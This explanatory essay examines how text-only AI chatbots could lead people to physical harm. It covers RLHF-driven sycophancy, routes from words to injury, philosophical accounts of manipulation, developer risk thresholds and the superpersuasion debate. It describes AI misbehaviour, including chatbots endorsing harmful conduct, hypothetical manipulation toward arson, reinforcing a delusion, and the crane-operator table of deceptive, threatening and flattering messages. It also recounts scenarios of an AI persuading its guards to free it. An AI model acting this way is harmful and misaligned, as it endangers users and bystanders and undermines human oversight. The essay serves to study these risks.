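# How text-only AI could lead people to cause physical harm, and when text itself is an information hazard

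## What a text-only AI system is and how its words can lead to physical harm

A text-only AI system outputs only language. It has no robot arm, bank account or email address, and it can't run programs on anyone's computer. It can affect the physical world only through people who read or hear its words. The simplest chatbots are text-only systems. Two questions about such systems are whether their words could lead people to hurt themselves or others, or to misuse dangerous machinery, and whether some text injures its readers even if nobody acts on it.

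Synthetic speech counts as text under this definition. A voice adds tone and pace, but it carries only language, and the listener still has to act before anything physical happens. Images and video do not count, since a forged photograph can mislead in ways that a sentence cannot. Computer code is a borderline case. A system remains text-only if it writes a program for a user to read and run, but not if its code goes straight to a machine that executes it, because the system then has a tool.

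Whether an AI system is text-only depends on the product built around the model, so the same model can be text-only in one product and not in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

Many AI products in 2026 are no longer text-only. According to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), OpenAI's Dots, assistants that work inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access. The company extended them to its $20-a-month plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the store's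 policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A text-only system could at most explain how to ask for the refund. Text-only systems therefore show the minimum that an AI system can do. An agent with an email account can also do everything a text-only system can, so it can cause any harm that text alone can cause.

### How a chatbot produces its answers and adapts them to one user

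Today's chatbots are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections in its network when it predicts badly. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the kind of answer people prefer. The finished model answers a question by generating one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it. This process does not check the answer against the facts, which is one reason a fluent answer can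 be false.

A long conversation changes what the model is likely to write without changing the model itself. At each turn, the model receives the transcript so far and generates a reply that fits it, so the user's worries, vocabulary and opinions influence the next answer. Some services also keep a profile of the user and give it to the model at the start of later conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI strengthened ChatGPT's personalization and improved the accuracy of its default model. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that these changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

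### Sycophancy and its sources

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. A chatbot can flatter users while contradicting what they say, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers "You did what's right for you." *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. When given statements about potentially harmful conduct, in categories that included deception and self-harm, the models endorsed the conduct in 47 percent of the replies that explicitly took a side.

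Training on human approval can produce this tendency. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score any answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model can learn that preference, and the adjustment magnifies it.

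*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealized formula for how training changes a model's answers. The probability of an answer after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose that a model at first agrees with a certain mistake in 30 answers out of 100, and that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. Agreement rises to about 54 in 100 when β is 1 and to 76 when β is 2. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake before training changes much less, because the probability being multiplied is so small.

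Real reward models do favor answers that agree with a user's mistake, though on a minority of questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

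How much human raters are to blame is less certain. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgments and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer only weakly, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. This is consistent with the amplification argument, since a small average can hide a large tilt on particular questions. In one collection, which recorded votes by users of a public website, the margin reached 23.4 points on mistaken claims about morals and relationships. In another, which sampled raters from five countries, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

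Pressure toward sycophancy can also come from another AI model, if developers use one as the grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that telling a grader to reward qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony could lead it to reward agreement. A small model trained under such a grader agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained under a grader with the opposite instructions. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to show it. Some sycophancy may also precede post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that one group found it in models that had only been pre-trained, but that the result did not hold up on OpenAI's models at the same stage. Human approval can therefore produce sycophancy, but it is probably one of several sources. Developers have little commercial reason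 to remove it, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again.

A chatbot tends to be more sycophantic when it has information about its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gathered two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that models tended to become more agreeable when given this history, most of all as a memory profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement in all fourteen models tested, by about 7 points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Even without a profile, long conversations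 full of personal details raised agreement by about 2 points. An equally long exchange about mathematics and science lowered it slightly, so length alone does not explain the rise.

The users' attitude mattered more than any of this. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time when the message showed a user closed to disagreement, and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it. A person fixed in a dangerous belief is likely to sound closed to disagreement. The test used single replies to synthetic users, and the models were older than the ones that now run Dots, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its current size.

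### Five routes from words to injury

*Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (Mei, Kabir and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to classify text that leads to physical harm. It grades sentences by how much reasoning a reader needs to see the danger. Overtly unsafe text refers to violence explicitly. Covertly unsafe text, such as the advice to "pour water on a grease fire," sounds harmless to readers who lack the relevant knowledge. Indirectly unsafe text, such as an insult, contributes to an injury only in combination with something else, such as the reader's poor mental health. The scheme works well for single sentences. But a chatbot's influence may build up over hundreds of messages, none of them alarming by itself, and for such cases it is more useful to classify text by what happens to the reader, which can be any of five things.

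The system may persuade or manipulate someone into a harmful act, where manipulation means influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In a hypothetical case, a man tells a companion chatbot about a quarrel with his former business partner. For a month the chatbot keeps bringing up his humiliation, and it begins to present revenge as the way to recover his pride. He then sets fire to the partner's warehouse with a watchman inside, which he had no intention of doing when the month began. Manipulation can also lead people to act against their own interests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes a case in which a model uses fear to push someone into a healthcare decision that damages their health.

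The system may instead strengthen a false belief that the person then acts on. For example, a woman suspects that her neighbor is pumping poison through their building's ventilation. She asks a chatbot, which calls the suspicion reasonable and helps her interpret each new smell as further evidence. One night she attacks the neighbor, believing she is defending herself. Nobody urged her to attack, and the chatbot may never have mentioned violence. Once she held the belief firmly enough, her own reasoning led her to it. Sycophancy is most dangerous in cases like this, because the user already holds the false belief and the system only has to agree with it.

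A chatbot's mistaken advice can lead to harm even when the user is under no pressure and has no prior delusion. For example, a user asks whether the jack from his trunk will hold the car while he works underneath to replace part of the exhaust pipe. The chatbot says it will, and the jack slips. Mei and colleagues trace such advice to three defects in a system's information. The information may be false, as with the jack, or incomplete, as when a system recommends almond milk to someone with a nut allergy. It may also combine two suggestions that are safe separately but dangerous together. Incomplete information is difficult for developers to handle because the same sentence is good advice for most users and harmful to a few.

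Enabling information is information that a reader can use to harm others. For example, a man who has already decided to poison a rival asks a chatbot for a suitable substance, and its answer gives him the means to carry out his plan. The problem is serious, but its central questions are who is asking and how much the answer adds to what that person could find elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats its gravest form, help with biological and chemical weapons, separately from influence and manipulation. This report does not cover enabling information; it covers persuasion into harmful acts, strengthened false beliefs, mistaken advice and content that harms the reader directly.

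In that last case, reading the content causes the harm, without anyone using it as instructions. For example, a patient starting a new tablet asks a chatbot about side effects and gets a long, vivid description of dizziness and nausea. Within an hour, her expectation makes her dizzy and sick, even though the pharmacy has given her inert tablets by mistake. If the description is accurate for the real drug, it also poses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

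An actual case may follow more than one of these routes. For example, a person whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged may then ask it for advice. None of these routes requires the system to want harm, or to want anything. Harm can follow from a mistake, like the wrong answer about the jack, or from information that may have been entirely accurate, like the description of the side effects. Even persuasion needs no hostile purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several studies have found that products developers optimized for user engagement can foster psychological dependence, reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage dangerous actions. In the warehouse case, a system that had only learned to write whatever kept the man talking could have kept bringing up his humiliation because he always answered when it did.

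## What counts as manipulation, and how it differs from persuasion, coercion and bad advice

If a human friend had treated the man in the warehouse case the way the chatbot did, most people would call it manipulation. It is less clear whether the word fits a program, partly because philosophers have not settled what it means even for people.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and nudging

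*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion, manipulation and deception for use in testing AI models. Persuasion is the general term for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion gives the person relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, is open about its goal, and works only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation influences a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

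These definitions exclude coercion and nudging. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices. A robbery victim who hands over a wallet at gunpoint is reasoning well but has only terrible options. Manipulation leaves the options unchanged and, in the philosopher Joseph Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions." Nudging changes how choices are presented without removing any, as when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level.

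People disagree about whether some nudges are also manipulative. Patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 percent survival rate instead of a 10 percent fatality rate. Some defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other, so deliberately choosing the more encouraging way can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a man to bump a rival for the same job out of the door to make him late for his interview.

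Bad advice differs from all of these. The wrong answer about the car jack gave the user a false premise but didn't interfere with their reasoning.

Such definitions draw on philosophical accounts that differ on what all manipulation has in common. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits gaslighting and misdirection well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, because the target usually knows what the other person is doing. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle proposed instead that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. In the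 warehouse case, the chatbot manipulated the man's attention in this way by repeatedly returning it to an old quarrel.

Noggle's early account also has trouble with nagging. A parent who buys a nagging child a phone to get some peace may have no false belief and no unsuitable emotion. So in 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgment. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless about whether their method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulation has a strict definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and not being open, with clear cases at either end and no sharp boundary between them.

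### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to the person's reasoning. Every case of manipulation involves it, because even trying to manipulate someone fails to respect their ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. Suppose a drunk man tells a chatbot he is about to drive home, and it falsely claims there is a police checkpoint on his route, so he takes a taxi. The lie subverted his reasoning but left him better off, so there was process harm but no outcome harm. In the car jack case, the user suffered a serious injury even though nothing had subverted his reasoning.

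Scholars disagree about how much process harm matters by itself. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation is always harmful to some degree, even where other considerations outweigh the harm. On that view, the invented checkpoint may have been justified, but an honest warning would have been better if it had worked. Some philosophers think the presumption against manipulation can disappear altogether, as it does for a feint in sports, leaving no moral reason to prefer an honest method. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments.

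The definition of outcome harm is too narrow for cases of physical injury because it leaves out harm to bystanders. Akbulut and colleagues judge an outcome by the interests of the person whom the system influenced, which suits their experiments on investments, dietary supplements and public policy. But in the warehouse case, the person in greatest danger was the watchman, who never read anything the chatbot wrote.

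The distinction also affects how developers test a model. Akbulut and colleagues estimate process harm by measuring a model's propensity to manipulate, which is the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They estimate outcome harm by measuring efficacy, meaning how far people change their beliefs or actions. Developers can measure propensity by reading transcripts, but it did not consistently predict efficacy in these experiments.

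### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Several of the definitions above contain the word "deliberately" or imply a purpose. Whether a large language model can do anything deliberately is an open question.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires intention. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, places Noggle's theory in this group and considers it the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. Requiring intention explains why the same false sentence can be a lie from one speaker and a mistake from another. Applied strictly, this requirement implies that a chatbot without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, although a person could still use it to manipulate someone.

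The intent view may be too strict even for people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who feels neglected by some of her relatives and showers them with expensive presents. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend to. Children also behave manipulatively before they are old enough to form complicated plans. If people can manipulate without meaning to, a machine's lack of conscious intentions does not show that it cannot manipulate. Defenders of the intent view can deny that Joan is manipulative, or they can say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. If they say the latter, they concede much of the point, because the looser sense would cover the cases that worry people about chatbots.

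On the rival mechanism view, whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works, regardless of the influencer's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different kinds of content and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase some behavior, such as staying on a platform. It could end up with elements that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. The chatbot in the warehouse case is a conversational version of this algorithm. On the mechanism view, both manipulate, because they impair the user's reasoning just as a human manipulator would.

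It is hard to say which mechanisms of influence count as manipulation. If all non-rational influence does, then so do graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The mechanism alone also can't separate deception from honest error, because a false sentence affects a trusting reader in the same way whether the writer is lying or mistaken. Klenk's idea of carelessness partly solves these problems. A developer who tunes a system purely to keep people talking has shown no concern for whether it gives them good reasons, while one who trains it to be accurate has shown some, even if it still makes mistakes. But if manipulation depends on the developer's care, two chatbots could send identical messages and only one would be manipulative.

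Another definition ignores intent and method and counts influence as manipulation if it leads people to believe or do something against their interests. This is practical because harm is easier to establish than intent. But the definition leaves out failed attempts, such as a guilt trip that the target shrugs off, and includes honest advice that turns out badly. It also would not count the chatbot that invented a police checkpoint as manipulative. Philosophers rarely if ever claim that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target, since it seems possible to wrong people by manipulating them for their own good.

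The mechanism view is the most useful for explaining how text leads to injury, although its boundaries are unclear. Investigators can apply it to a transcript without deciding whether machines have minds, and it identifies the cases in which readers' own judgment no longer protects them. Intentions still matter for assigning blame, and effects for judging how serious a case is. DeepMind's researchers take a similar approach in practice. Their definition of manipulation includes the word "deliberately," but they measure it by having a language model search replies for the eight cues, without having to establish intent. They even used this measure on conversations where the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative cues.

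### Six messages to a crane operator

Suppose a crane operator asks a text-only assistant whether to lift a concrete wall panel. The crane's load chart, which lists the maximum safe load at each distance, allows 8.0 tonnes at the required distance. The panel weighs 8.6 tonnes, so the lift is unsafe. Each of the following messages supports the lift anyway.

| Message | Class | Reason for the classification |
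|---|---|---|
| "The panel weighs 7.6 tonnes, so you're within the limit." | Honest error | The system confused the panel with a lighter one on the delivery list. |
| "You'd be 0.6 tonnes over the chart. But a storm is due tonight and the wall has no bracing, so I think waiting is riskier." | Rational persuasion | Every fact is true, and the operator can check and weigh each one. |
| "You have five minutes to decide, or the whole job falls through." | False urgency | No deadline exists, and the message discourages the operator from stopping to think. |
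| "The site engineer has approved this lift." | Deception | The engineer refused, the refusal appears earlier in the conversation, and the system contradicts it to get the lift done. |
| "Your manager reads these chats. Refuse, and you'll lose your job." | Threat | It attaches a penalty to the safe choice and gives no reason to think the lift is safe. |
| "An operator with your touch doesn't need a chart." | Flattery | It appeals to pride, which has no bearing on what the crane can hold. |

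If the operator makes the lift and the panel falls on a coworker, the injury is the same in all six cases, but the damage to the operator's reasoning differs. The wrong weight and the argument about the storm don't impair that reasoning, yet either could still lead to a death, so rational persuasion can be dangerous. The argument about the storm is weak because it leaves out other choices, such as bracing the wall and waiting for a bigger crane. But its steps are stated openly, so an experienced operator has a fair chance of noticing what is missing.

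The threat is the hardest message to classify. It is coercion if losing the job would leave the operator without an acceptable alternative. The philosophers Michael Kligman and Charles Culver set the threshold for coercion at incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. An operator who could find work elsewhere the next day faces only pressure, which some philosophers regard as a form of manipulation. If the manager does not read the chats, the threat is also deceptive.

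The wording of a message may not be enough to classify it. "The panel weighs 7.6 tonnes" would be deception if the system had the correct figure and gave a lower one to get the lift done. "You have five minutes to decide" would be useful information if the rental company were about to take the crane away. A reviewer also needs to find out what was true on the site and what information the system had.

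Whether flattery counts as manipulation depends on the theory. The assistant might flatter the operator only because human raters preferred flattering answers during its training. On the intent view, this isn't manipulation, because nobody intended the lift. On the mechanism view it is, because the operator acted out of pride instead of asking about the weight. Someone who looks only at effects would find no manipulation until the panel fell.

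A test for manipulation can also miss flattery. The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues count include false urgency but not flattery, so a very sycophantic model could have a low propensity score. They mention another test, DarkBench, that does include sycophancy.

### Where laws and developers set the threshold

Lawmakers and developers have to decide how much potential harm is enough for a rule to apply. Their thresholds range from one serious injury to thousands of deaths.

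Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. As adopted in 2024, it bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both bans apply only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which is why Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. But how the influence works also matters, since the technique must impair the person's decision. The article does not require intent, because the distortion may be either the technique's objective or its effect. Harm to other people also counts. A single crane accident could therefore fall under the ban if flattery or false urgency caused it. An honest mistake about the panel's weight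 probably would not, because a mistake is not a manipulative or deceptive technique.

The European Commission published the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on general-purpose AI in 2025. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This category covers systems that distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions for others, so manipulation of a single crane operator is unlikely to qualify.

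In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless its developer takes precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 17, applies this level to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, if the likely result is additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Once a model reaches this level, DeepMind may release it widely only after its reviewers have accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

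DeepMind calls the level exploratory. It advises against very costly protection for such a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because it thinks harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It also treats manipulation as a kind of misuse, in which someone exploits the model to cause harm. This leaves a gap, because a chatbot may encourage a user's delusion without any malicious person being involved.

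OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its tracked risks in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria but did not go through them one by one. The last criterion is a likely obstacle, since the effects of many separate conversations would accumulate gradually. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns persuasion to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and to investigations of misuse.

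OpenAI brought manipulation back as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, to comply with a California law and the EU Code. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Systemic harms include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

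When OpenAI published the newer document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That may change, as Constantin (2026) reported on August 18 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it assessed its new Astra model in *Path to Astra*.

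Both companies have other policies for smaller harms, so they don't necessarily ignore deaths that fall below these thresholds. But the thresholds are poorly suited to chatbots, which talk to people one at a time. If a chatbot's tendency to flatter users led one in every 200,000 of them to a fatal act, a product with a billion users would contribute to 5,000 deaths. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework, but most of the deaths would happen in separate incidents, and perhaps no single incident would kill close to 50 people.

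## The argument that words are enough, and the reply that words have limits

A text-only system could lead to deaths without being unusually persuasive, provided that enough people use it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The system talks with very many people, some of whom are able to do serious harm.
2. Words from a distant, unseen source have moved some people to do physical harm.
3. AI can exert that influence at least as well as the people who did so.
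4. The checks on harmful acts sometimes fail.

If all four are true, a widely used text-only system will probably contribute to some physical harm, even if nobody intends it. This is probable rather than certain because the premises could be true of different people. For example, the users who run chemical plants may not be the ones who follow a chatbot's advice. Harm follows only if the same person uses the system, acts on its words, has the means to cause harm and meets no obstacle. A system with more users is more likely to have one who meets all four conditions.

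The premise about numbers is the easiest to accept. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), and most adults can drive a car or light a fire. The premise about distant words rests on human precedents, such as callers who gave orders by telephone to people they had never met. The premise about AI requires only that a system match those callers. The same paper found that AI outdid champion debaters and professional fundraisers, although it measured political opinions and donations, not willingness to hurt anyone. The checks include a person's conscience, a friend who notices that something is wrong, a coworker who refuses to help and a switch that stops the machine, but accidents and violent crimes still happen every day.

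### Early versions of the argument

Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, made an earlier and more dramatic version of the argument. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation, along with hacking and strategizing, among six skills an AI would need to take over the world. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski's critical talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, summarizes the scenario, in which a machine improves its own intelligence until it understands human emotions well enough to talk people into connecting it to the internet, giving it access to factories or making custom DNA for it. In role-played experiments, a person posing as a confined AI talked the person playing its guard into letting the AI out.

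Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, included persuasion in a list of claims addressed to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In a 2016 reply, Caplan agreed that an AI with a harmful goal would have reason to persuade its programmers that it was friendly. But he saw no reason to expect AI to gain ability as fast as Yudkowsky's scenarios required.

In these scenarios, the machine has a goal that its makers did not want, and its words have to influence particular people, such as the programmers who control the internet connection. The four-premise argument does not depend on either condition, so it would also apply to a chatbot with no goals whose harmful words reached someone by chance.

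### Ten words, a cat and a costly request

Caplan stated the best-known objection in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin had conceded that there are limits to how much even a superintelligent machine could manipulate people. Caplan answered that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself." "Words don't work that way," he added, and Wiblin agreed.

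Elsewhere in the interview, Caplan gave a more general reason to doubt how much intelligence can do by itself. Making something usually takes several inputs, and more of one can't fully replace another. A carmaker, for example, can't use half as much material by hiring twice as many workers. Caplan was talking about weapons, where someone with good advice still needs a laboratory, but the reasoning also applies to persuasion. The listener's trust, time and existing wishes are inputs too, and cleverer wording may not make up for a lack of them.

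Ceglowski makes a similar point with animals in his talk. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat, but even after a career spent studying feline motivation, he could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. Ceglowski chose Hawking, who was almost completely paralyzed, because an AI on a server would also lack a body and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants." Einstein could have tried to grab the cat, but intelligence would not have decided the outcome, and he might still have failed. Even groups of people with machine guns can fail against less intelligent animals, as Australian soldiers did in the 1930s when they set out to kill emus and the birds scattered.

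Ceglowski also doubted that a machine far more intelligent than people could think like a person, since people can't think like cats. This doubt was reasonable in 2016, but it fits language models poorly because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. People also understand sentences, which cats do not. Hawking's task is hard partly because he has to get one particular cat into the carrier. If any cat would do, someone could leave open carriers in ten thousand homes, and a few would have a cat inside by evening.

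In the same talk on Idle Words, Ceglowski describes driving home at night through the forests of Vermont while listening to a radio show about conspiracies and UFOs. He would sometimes pull over under a streetlight, convinced that an abduction was about to happen. The show changed what he did, though harmlessly. He later came to favor judging strange claims by their setting as well as their content. If visitors in matching robes give an airtight argument that a UFO is on its way, the robes are a reason to distrust it. Chatbot users can protect themselves in the same way, since they usually know they are talking to a machine and can close the window. This protection weakens once someone comes to trust the machine as an adviser.

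The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more precise objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They noted that people in persuasion tests have little to lose by being persuaded. In one set of tests, researchers asked some people only whether they believed a claim, and asked others to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any AI. Success in such tests may be weak evidence that a system could talk someone into a dangerous act.

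*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, calls this prediction baseless. It cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates, and suicides that people have linked to chatbots. The debate results do not answer the objection, because people risk almost nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The suicides are more relevant, but the reported links do not prove that the chatbots' words caused them.

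The four-premise argument can hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. They predicted that AI would not surpass trained humans, but the argument only requires AI to match the people whose words have already led to harm. A harmful act also does not always look like a sacrifice to the person who commits it. The woman who believes her neighbor is poisoning the ventilation thinks she is saving her own life, so a chatbot that strengthened her belief would not have to overcome her self-interest.

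### Levels of superpersuasion

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "superpersuasion," which can mean anything from outselling a good salesperson to controlling someone's limbs. Some people include bribery, blackmail and deception, while others mean only ordinary talk that wins every argument. It helps to divide persuasive ability into five levels, the fourth of which has two versions.

| Level | What a system could do | Main reason for doubt |
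|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of well-supported claims, but less reliably than a friend or a decent salesperson could | Little, since chatbots already do this |
| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a determined friend or the best salesperson at a car dealership | People often give in for money, company or status, which text cannot supply |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a new cause | Famous leaders also depended on circumstances and on wide publicity |
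| 4a. Leader for each listener | Persuade at that level in a huge number of separately tailored conversations | Tailoring to each person may add little to tailoring for a hundred or so types |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do things they would never normally do, by means they cannot understand | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject and may be partly playing along |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Produce any action the body is capable of | Too little information passes through a conversation to model or steer a brain |

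Historical examples do not settle how much influence a text-only system could gain. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, but it depended on their belief that he could heal their son, and his enemies ended it by killing him. This suggests that persuasive power depends partly on the situation. But the most persuasive people in history had to sleep, could hold only one conversation at a time and learned from a single lifetime of experience. There is no obvious reason for a machine to have exactly the same limit.

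The strongest reason to doubt the top levels is that conversation is a narrow channel. A chess program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, because skill cannot create moves that the board does not allow. A text-only system is similarly restricted, since it receives little beyond what the user types and can send back only text. Two people may also write the same message for different reasons that the system cannot detect. They are like two computers that show identical screens but run different operating systems, where an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other.

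Supporters of the top levels can point out that for every action a person can physically perform, some brain state would produce it. Scientists have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, and researchers can construct innocent-looking inputs that make an AI model produce a chosen output. But the rat experiments required adding light-sensitive proteins to the neurons and getting light to the exposed brain, and the AI researchers could inspect every number inside the model. A chatbot has neither kind of access to its user. A seizure is also much cruder than a purposeful act, and the brain, like the weather, may be too chaotic to predict in detail for long. Arbitrary control through text therefore looks very unlikely, and the hypnotic level is doubtful.

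An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the idea that the length and speed of messages matter. Their AI normally answered almost at once, with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero. In that setting, the AI's greater intelligence gave it no detectable advantage. But ordinary chatbots have no such limit, so they can send more text, and send it faster, than a human correspondent can.

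None of the four premises requires the top levels. A system at the second level would be about as persuasive as an ordinary person, and ordinary people have talked others into doing terrible things. Even a system at the first level might be dangerous to a user who already wants to hear what it writes. So the argument holds even if Caplan is right that no sequence of words works like a remote control.

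### Long conversations and willing listeners

Caplan's example allows ten words, but most people who confide in a chatbot read many more. Ten replies a day of the length that Hackenburg and colleagues recorded add up to about 88,000 words in a month, as many as in a novel. Unlike a novel, a chatbot responds to its reader. If the user rejects one explanation of a coworker's behavior, the next reply offers another. In the warehouse case, no single message would have made the man set the fire, but each one built on the effect of the last.

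A longer conversation also gives the checks more time to work. Over a month, the man's anger might have faded, or he might have mentioned the plan to his sister, who might have called someone. So the danger doesn't simply grow with the length of the conversation, and long conversations are most dangerous for people who talk to few others.

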